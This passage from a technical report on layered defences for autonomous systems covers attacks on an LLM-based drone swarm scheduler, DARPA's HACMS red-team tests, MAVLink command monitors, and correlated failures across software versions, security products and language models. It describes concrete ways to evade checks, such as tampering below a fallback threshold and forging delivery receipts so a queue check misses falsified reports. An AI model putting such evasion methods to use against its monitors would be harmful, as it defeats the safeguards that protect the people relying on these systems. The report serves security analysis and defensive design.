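If the field were a square two kilometres across, possible path losses would range from 73 to 121 decibels, and the integrity gate would let through much larger misstatements. The swarm would then rely mainly on the cross-check to catch them. In the simulation, the cross-check used an exact formula for path loss, which no real swarm has, because trees and buildings weaken signals unpredictably. The team calculated that if the formula were typically wrong by 4 decibels, an attacker could misstate a loss by 14 decibels, a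 factor of about 25 in signal power, compared with 1.7 decibels if the formula were exact.

The harm scores also depend on how well the swarm normally performs. When the team improved the radio links for the reference scheduler, its harm score under attack rose from 6.4 to 52.5, even though it lost fewer packets than before (433 instead of 512). Normal losses had fallen from 80 packets to 8, so the same attack produced a much higher ratio. A harm score of 2.24 in this swarm is therefore a poor guide to the score in another.

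The scheduler was a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, and it reached its limit on written reasoning in every decision. Removing the reasoning changed the assignment in all ten test cases, so raising the limit might change the scheduler's decisions and its weaknesses. A more capable model might detect that its reports had stopped changing, but that might not be enough. In *α³-SecBench* (2026), a benchmark for drone agents based on language models, many agents reliably detected abnormal behaviour and raised alerts but were inconsistent at limiting the damage and choosing safe actions.

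An attacker could also avoid triggering the fallback, which requires objections in four of the last five slots, by tampering with only three slots in every five. The model would then alternate between fresh reports and ones up to three slots old. This would probably do much less damage than a frozen report, but the team did not test this attack.

The queue check depends most on the assumption that the attacker cannot alter the drones' delivery receipts. Homaei and colleagues state that an attacker who controlled both the reports and the receipts could make the implied arrivals exactly right. For example, a sensor's backlog falls from 30 to 10 after a drone collects 24 packets and 4 arrive. An attacker who wants the sensor neglected halves both backlog reports, to 15 and 5, and changes the receipt from 24 packets to 14. The implied arrivals are still 5 − (15 − 14) = 4, so the queue check does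 not detect the attack.

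## The helicopter whose software was isolated and then attacked

The swarm's queue check fails if an attacker who has taken over one program can also alter another program's data. Isolation means keeping programs apart to prevent this. The best-known test on real aircraft comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional attackers then spent weeks trying to break in, and in later rounds they started from inside the aircraft's computer. They failed, though DARPA presents the result as more complete than the engineers do in their papers.

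### How the attackers took over the original aircraft

The attackers, called the Red Team, first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the team took less than an hour to compromise Little Bird. The weaknesses were configuration and memory problems involving third-party components.

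In a typical memory error, a program writes past the end of the space it reserved for a message. An attacker who chooses the message can sometimes use this to run their own code. This danger differs from false data because the attacker then controls the software that is supposed to check the data.

### Rebuilding the software

In the first 18-month phase, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the drone would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication.

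DARPA's *HACMS* says that about 80,000 of 100,000 lines were rewritten "with formal methods", meaning mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. That claim is weaker than it sounds. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, points out that the Ivory language makes code robust against crashes but does not show that the code computes the right thing.

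In the second phase, the engineers gave the quadcopter two computers, as Little Bird had. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer talks to the ground station and runs the camera. The engineers left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, because designers can rarely replace everything on a real aircraft. They used seL4 to confine Linux and the camera software to their own partition, a walled-off section of the mission computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that controls access to memory and hardware.

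Boeing's engineers converted Little Bird in stages. They first ran the old mission software, 87,000 lines of C++, inside a single partition. This added no security, but it let them split the software into several partitions and then replace the critical parts, such as cryptography and communications, with new code.

### What a partition can read, write and call

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program cannot forge one. Suppose an attacker controls everything in the quadcopter's camera partition:

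1. **Read.** The attacker tries to read the encryption keys. The kernel manages the table that tells the processor which memory each partition can reach. The camera's table has no entry for the keys, so the attempt fails.
2. **Write.** The attacker tries to overwrite a flight command and fails for the same reason.
3. **Call.** The attacker can send messages only through channels for which the partition holds a capability. The camera has a channel to the trusted cryptography component, for sending image data to the ground, but none to the flight computer.
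4. **Gain more rights.** The attacker asks the kernel for a new capability. The kernel never gives a partition more authority than the system's access policy allows.

Administrator ("root") access to Linux changes none of this, because the kernel runs underneath Linux and limits what all of it can do.

The main proof about seL4 shows that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave only as its specification allows. Further proofs show that a partition cannot read or modify another partition's data without permission, or acquire extra authority.

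These proofs assume that the hardware is correct, and they exclude timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Klein and colleagues had verified a model of the code that sets up the partitions at start-up, but not its implementation. The argument that isolating the partitions ensures that only authorised commands reach the flight computer was informal and also assumed sound cryptography. Such assumptions can fail. Fisher and colleagues recall that in 2011 a researcher found bugs in a formally verified compiler, in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware.

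The proofs also apply only to particular processors. According to Klein and colleagues, the full set held for the ARMv7 design, but only the central proof was complete for the variant with hardware support for virtual machines. The quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on a chip of that kind, and Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which Klein and colleagues list no current proof. The isolation proofs therefore probably did not cover the exact kernel on either aircraft, and DARPA overstates the protection when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, later completed the security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors in August 2026.

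### Six weeks of attacks, then a flight

The Red Team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members also joined design meetings. The tests did not include physical attacks or radio jamming.

| Test | Where the attackers started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter and Little Bird | Outside | Took control of both |
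| Quadcopter after phase 1, six weeks | Outside, by radio | Found no way in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2, six weeks | Outside, and inside the camera partition with root access | Could not break in from outside, leave the partition or disrupt the aircraft |
| Quadcopter in flight, phase 2 | Inside the camera partition | Destroyed the camera software; flight-critical functions carried on |
| Little Bird in flight, phase 3 | An infected USB device and malicious camera software | Could not affect safe flight |

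The phase 2 ground test is the most informative. Six weeks without a break-in is little evidence of what would happen after one, so the programme started the attackers inside the aircraft. The swarm study's ladder of attackers used the same idea. Starting inside also helps to separate the effects of the changes. The engineers had changed the code, the authentication and the partitions together, but an attacker already inside the aircraft has bypassed the outer defences, so the result depends mostly on isolation.

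In the Little Bird flights, the USB virus tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the final software stopped both attacks.

### DARPA's account and the engineers' papers

DARPA says two test pilots were on board during the attack, and its brochure *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* dates the HACMS demonstration to 2016. Klein and colleagues describe a flight in February 2017 with a safety pilot who never touched the controls. Little Bird has room for two pilots and was attacked on several flights, so the two accounts may describe different ones.

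More importantly, the accounts differ on what the attackers did in the air. DARPA describes the flight as a repeat of the hacking experiment, with the pilots' lives at risk, while Cofer and colleagues describe two prepared attacks with specific goals. The flights showed that the protection worked on a real aircraft without degrading its performance, but the open-ended search on the ground is better evidence of security.

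DARPA also writes that nobody has successfully hacked the system "to this day". The Red Team's final report was more measured, calling the vehicles resilient "against most forms of attack" and reporting no isolation failures in the verified components. Cofer and colleagues limit their claim to the re-engineered software, which was most but not all of the software on Little Bird. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

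### What isolation adds to checks on data

Unlike the checks in the earlier cases, isolation limits an attack even if nobody notices it. It has no detection threshold for a patient attacker to stay below, and it raises no false alarms.

The aircraft can still lose whatever function the compromised partition performed. Losing the camera matters little if it only films the ground, but an aircraft that navigates by camera would need a fallback.

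The attacker can also misuse the partition's permitted channels. Because of isolation, the worst that compromised camera software could do on Little Bird was send false data to the mission manager, the program that directs the flight. The mission manager therefore still had to validate that data, which requires the kinds of check described earlier.

Spoofed sensor readings can get past software isolation because they arrive through a permitted channel. In phase 3, both aircraft gained a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Suppose the boundary is 300 metres to the east, and a spoofer shifts the reported position 500 metres to the west. If the geofence has no other source of position, the helicopter can fly 500 metres past the boundary before the monitor reacts, even if the monitor's code is correct.

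### Valid commands that do harm

The HACMS engineers assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. This is reasonable for a military drone, whose operator might have good reason to crash it. But it also means that an attacker who takes over the ground station can give any command.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, study this gap in drones that use MAVLink, a common protocol with more than 300 commands. They call these attacks stealthy because every command is valid, not because the attacker stays below a detector's threshold. They give three examples:

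- **Dangerous settings.** PX4 lets an operator raise the maximum rate at which the drone pitches from 220 degrees per second to 1,800. Earlier researchers had found that 221 could cause a crash when two related settings were high.
- **A command at the wrong time.** ArduPilot's documentation says that a drone should not release its parachute while climbing, but the software did not enforce this.
- **Leftover waypoints.** A ground station announces how many waypoints it will send and then sends a different number. In one real incident, failed uploads left waypoints in memory, and the drone began to follow the old mission during the next one.

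Their defence adds DATUM, a monitor that checks each command's values, order and preconditions. An attacker who controls the drone's networking software could bypass DATUM by sending commands straight to the flight software, so the team uses seL4 to isolate the networking software and force every command through the monitor. The monitor is still needed because isolation does not check the commands it lets through.

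DATUM detected all three attacks. The delays and memory use below come from simulated flights:

| Set-up | Message delay, ArduPilot | Message delay, PX4 | Memory, ArduPilot | Memory, PX4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

Most of the extra delay on PX4 comes from passing messages between partitions, which Amorim and colleagues think they can speed up. The monitor adds only about a quarter of a millisecond.

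The detection result is weaker evidence. The researchers sent the monitor the messages from three known attacks, for which they had designed rules, and confirmed that it recognised them. The test did not include an attempt to break out of the networking partition, and the researchers do not report how often the monitor would reject harmless commands.

Writing good rules is also difficult. For the pitch setting, the paper suggests a rule of this form, where the *m* values are adjustable weights:

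maximum pitch rate ≤ (m₁ × pitch gain) × (m₂ × pitch-rate gain) × (m₃ × feedforward)

The rule would need a different formula to work. PX4's default feedforward is zero, which makes the right-hand side zero, so the rule would reject even the default rate of 220. With positive weights and a higher feedforward, the rule would allow faster pitching as the settings that make it dangerous increase.

Even a good rule can block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled operator who releases the parachute early to slow the drone before a collision. A rule can also be too permissive. An attacker could send the correct number of waypoints, all within the permitted limits, and still direct the drone to the wrong place.

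### The falling cost of proof

seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to Klein and colleagues: 2 to design and write the kernel and 18 for all the proofs specific to it. Fisher and colleagues count 11 for the main proof and 9 more for improving the tools. Once the kernel's proofs existed, Klein and colleagues estimated that a new system built on it would need only person-weeks of proof work, provided that its security depended mainly on isolation.

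AI has since made new proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

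Claude's no-crash proofs build on fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 such tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes. For those inputs, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs don't cover functions that the tests never call, and they don't show that a library's output is correct. The property they establish is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, so the costs of the two efforts can't be compared directly.

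Other projects are filling some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in Little Bird's original mission computer. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. Cryptography was one of the parts assumed to be correct in the quadcopter's security argument.

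Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model's mistakes do no harm. That is true of the proofs, but people still have to choose what to prove. A proof can establish a precise property of software, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, but no proof about a receiver's code can establish that a satellite signal is genuine, because that depends on the world outside the receiver.

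## Whether separate layers fail separately

How much a second defence layer adds to the first depends on how often both miss the same attacks. Researchers have measured this overlap in ordinary software, security products and language models, and found that it ranges from slight to severe.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose two layers miss fractions *p* and *q* of all attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

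both miss = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, *ρ* is zero and 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second layer still stops 45% of the attacks that get past the first, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected it to stop 90%.

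False alarms also add up across layers. If five independent layers each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one of them does so 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). If the layers tend to raise false alarms at the same time, this figure is lower and they interrupt the machine less often.

### Why averages mislead when the attacker chooses

Layers can overlap even if they share no parts, simply because some attacks are hard for any detector. In this invented test, layers A and B fail independently within each type of attack:

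| Type of attack | Share of the test | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Difficult | 10% | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each layer misses 10% of attacks on average, but together they miss 6.8% rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently. These averages depend on the tester's mix of attacks. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to detect will send only those, and two out of three will get through. An attacker who can buy the same products and practise on them may find these attacks without inside knowledge.

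### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

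Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. They received 15 sample inputs with correct answers. To enter the experiment, each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

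The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. They counted any difference or crash as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results 99% of the time.

But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
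|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In total, 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. From each program's failure rate, the researchers calculated that there would be about 127 such inputs if the programs failed independently. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

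Voting still helped a great deal. Going by the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 37. If failures had been independent, as the theory assumed, the group would have failed on about one.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately get them wrong in similar ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. The common faults they first examined all involved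 programs from both universities.

### The critics' objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Students wrote the programs casually, so the quality was low | The average failure rate was 0.07%, better than any that the UCLA experiments had published, and UCLA also used students |
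| Two hundred tests are far too few for critical software | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 tests only checked that each was fit for the experiment |
| The problem was small and its six-page specification left little room for diversity | UCLA's programs were small too, and its 64-page specification left less room because it prescribed the algorithms |
| The experiment lacked strict rules to keep the programmers apart | The rules were the same as UCLA's, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart |
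| Voting gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors | A system that cannot give a result when it needs one has also failed |

Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics is convincing on most points. The best evidence for it is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. The critics' own experiment also provided no statistical test of independence to counter the reply. Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had studied, and it remained unclear whether it holds for large programs written by professionals.

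The objection about voting is stronger when a machine has a safe fallback. The Airbus A310 runs two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much, because the aircraft can keep flying safely using backup procedures. In such a design, a disagreement reveals a fault, and the main danger is that both programs make the same mistake.

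### From accidental faults to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the mathematics of software failures to intrusion detectors. For two detectors, they write the joint miss rate as:

both miss = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures whether layers A and B tend to miss the same attacks. In the invented test, it adds 5.8 percentage points to the 1% of attacks that both layers would be expected to miss if they were independent. The covariance can also be negative, in which case both layers miss the same attack less often than independent layers would.

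Suppose layer C also misses 10% of the test attacks overall, but misses 11% of the ordinary ones and only 1% of the difficult ones. Together, A and C miss 0.28% of the test attacks. An attacker who sends only difficult attacks gets past both about 0.8% of the time, compared with 67% for A and B. All three layers have the same average miss rate, so someone choosing by that average would have no reason to prefer C.

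To reduce overlap, designers can keep the layers physically apart and give them separate power supplies and developers. They can also force the layers to differ, for example by requiring different algorithms. The most demanding approach, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", is to choose each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Designers then need each layer's miss rate for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini note that testers often publish only averages.

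Whether layers are separate also depends on the attack. The internet's naming system has thirteen root servers at the top, designed to keep it running if any one of them survived. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, breaking into all thirteen takes about thirteen times as much work as breaking into one. If the attacker finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, breaking into the other twelve takes almost no extra work. And if false data planted in one server can spread to the rest, having thirteen gives the attacker more places to start.

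### How often security products miss the same attacks

Boggs, Du and Stolfo measured this overlap directly in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*. They let deliberately vulnerable computers open links from spam emails for five and a half weeks, which led to 1,463 infections. They kept the email, web addresses, network traffic and malicious file from each infection so they could test different kinds of products against the same attack. Many emails were slight variations of one another, and grouping them left 36 distinct attacks. A product got credit for an attack only if it detected every variation.

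| Products | Attacks missed, of 36 | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best antivirus program | 7 | – |
| Best list of dangerous web domains | 14 | – |
| Both | 3 | 2.7 |
| Both, plus the network monitor Snort | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both, plus the email filter SpamAssassin | 0 | 0.4 |

These layers failed almost independently, probably because a file scanner and a list of web domains examine different evidence. Across all pairs of products, failures overlapped slightly more than expected by chance, though for some pairs they overlapped less than expected.

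The result is encouraging, but thirty-six attacks are too few to measure a small correlation, and these came from criminals who sent the same spam to everyone. Boggs and colleagues expected domain lists and email filters to start failing against attackers who pick their victims and use new web addresses. SpamAssassin had an advantage because every attack in the study began with a spam email. The study didn't measure false alarms.

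Products of the same type can overlap much more in what they miss. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious files, resubmitting each file daily for about a month. Of the 496 pairs of engines, 91 missed nothing and 163 did better than the best single engine. In some other pairs, the weaker engine missed every file that the better one missed, so adding it gained nothing. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) removed the six weakest engines from the same data and found that 25% of pairs and 52% of groups of three missed nothing. Every file in these studies was malicious, so they too do not measure false alarms.

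Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity…*, ran two network monitors, Snort and Suricata, on recorded traffic in which they knew which connections were malicious. Raising an alarm when either monitor flagged a connection caught more attacks than using one monitor, but also caused more false alarms. Requiring both to flag it caught fewer attacks and caused fewer false alarms. The share of attacks that both monitors caught also changed as the suppliers updated their detection rules. In one set of recordings, it rose by 36% between the 2019 and 2020 rules, so a single measurement of this overlap can soon go out of date.

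### The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which was the plant's last automatic safeguard. Such a system shuts down the process if, for example, the pressure rises too far. Engineers keep it separate from the system that runs the process so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it. The plant's safety controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. Each had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, which protects against a random hardware fault in one of them but not against someone loading the same harmful program into all three.

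The connection was the Windows workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. The attackers gained remote access to it and could then send new code to the safety system. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

The malware, which the security firm FireEye named Triton, added the attackers' code to the controllers and left the normal program running. Some controllers detected that the code on their three processors no longer matched and switched to their safe state. This shut down the plant and led its owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

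The plant therefore escaped serious harm, partly because of a check against accidental faults and a mistake by the attackers. Without that mistake, they might have disabled the safety system unnoticed. Anyone who also controlled the main system could then have raised the pressure, and no automatic system would have stopped it. The safety system had its own controllers, but its independence also relied on one workstation and the position of a key.

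### Language models that make the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that having a second language model check the first one's plan, or following the majority of several models, adds less protection than might be expected from the number of models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the result. The study measured forecasting errors, which may not correlate in the same way as missed attacks. But if two model-based checks each missed 10% of attacks with a correlation of 0.77, the study's average, 7.9% of attacks would get past both.

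In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the weakest model's vote counts as much as the best one's, and a user may not know in advance which model is best. Still, if the errors had been independent, they should mostly have cancelled out in the vote.

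At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A system that treated any disagreement as a reason for caution, as the A310's flap control does, could use some of that knowledge, but with 15 models it would probably stop very often.

Choosing models from different companies makes shared errors somewhat less likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, so using better models may not prevent shared errors.

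These studies used ordinary questions, but an attacker could search for inputs that fool several models at once. About half of the successful new attacks on the defended office agents also worked on other versions of the software, which suggests that such a search could succeed.

Cheap code generation has also revived interest in N-version programming, which was once too expensive for most projects. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program. If the models share misconceptions about programming as they do about law, those versions could have more faults in common than the students' programs did.

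### A practical test of independence

Designers can look for overlap before an attack by tracing where each layer gets its data, code and keys, and who can change it.

Two layers can fail separately only if they use different data. LD3's camera gives a car a lane position that false satellite signals cannot shift. An aircraft's inertial unit, however, stops being a separate source when GPS keeps correcting it. Two language models that read the same false roadside notice also rely on the same data, even if different companies trained them.

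The layers should also run different code, including different libraries and operating systems, because an attacker could use one flaw in a shared component to take over both layers. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that having different people write the code isn't enough. It is better to give the layers different problems to solve. A program that checks a signature and one that checks whether a speed is physically possible have few opportunities to make the same mistake.

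If one key protects both the sensor reports and the records used to check them, anyone who steals it can forge both. Separate keys remove this weakness only if they are stored in different places.

A route that gives an attacker access to several layers is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because it often runs through something the design diagram omits, such as an update server, a technician's laptop or a remote-access account. The swarm's record of collected packets, for example, exposes false reports only if the attacker cannot also alter the record. A designer can look for shared routes by assuming that an attacker controls one component, listing every layer the attacker could then disable, rewrite or deceive, and repeating this for each component.

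Testers can then measure how often the second layer misses attacks that got past the first. They should do this separately for each type of attack and let the attacker adapt to both layers at once. Even if the two layers together miss none of 36 randomly chosen attacks, their true joint miss rate could still be about 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attacks without a miss.

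No practical test is large enough to measure the rarest failures. US aviation rules in effect allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that failures are independent at that level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Multiplying the failure rates of two layers to reach such a figure therefore relies on an unsupported assumption that the layers fail independently.
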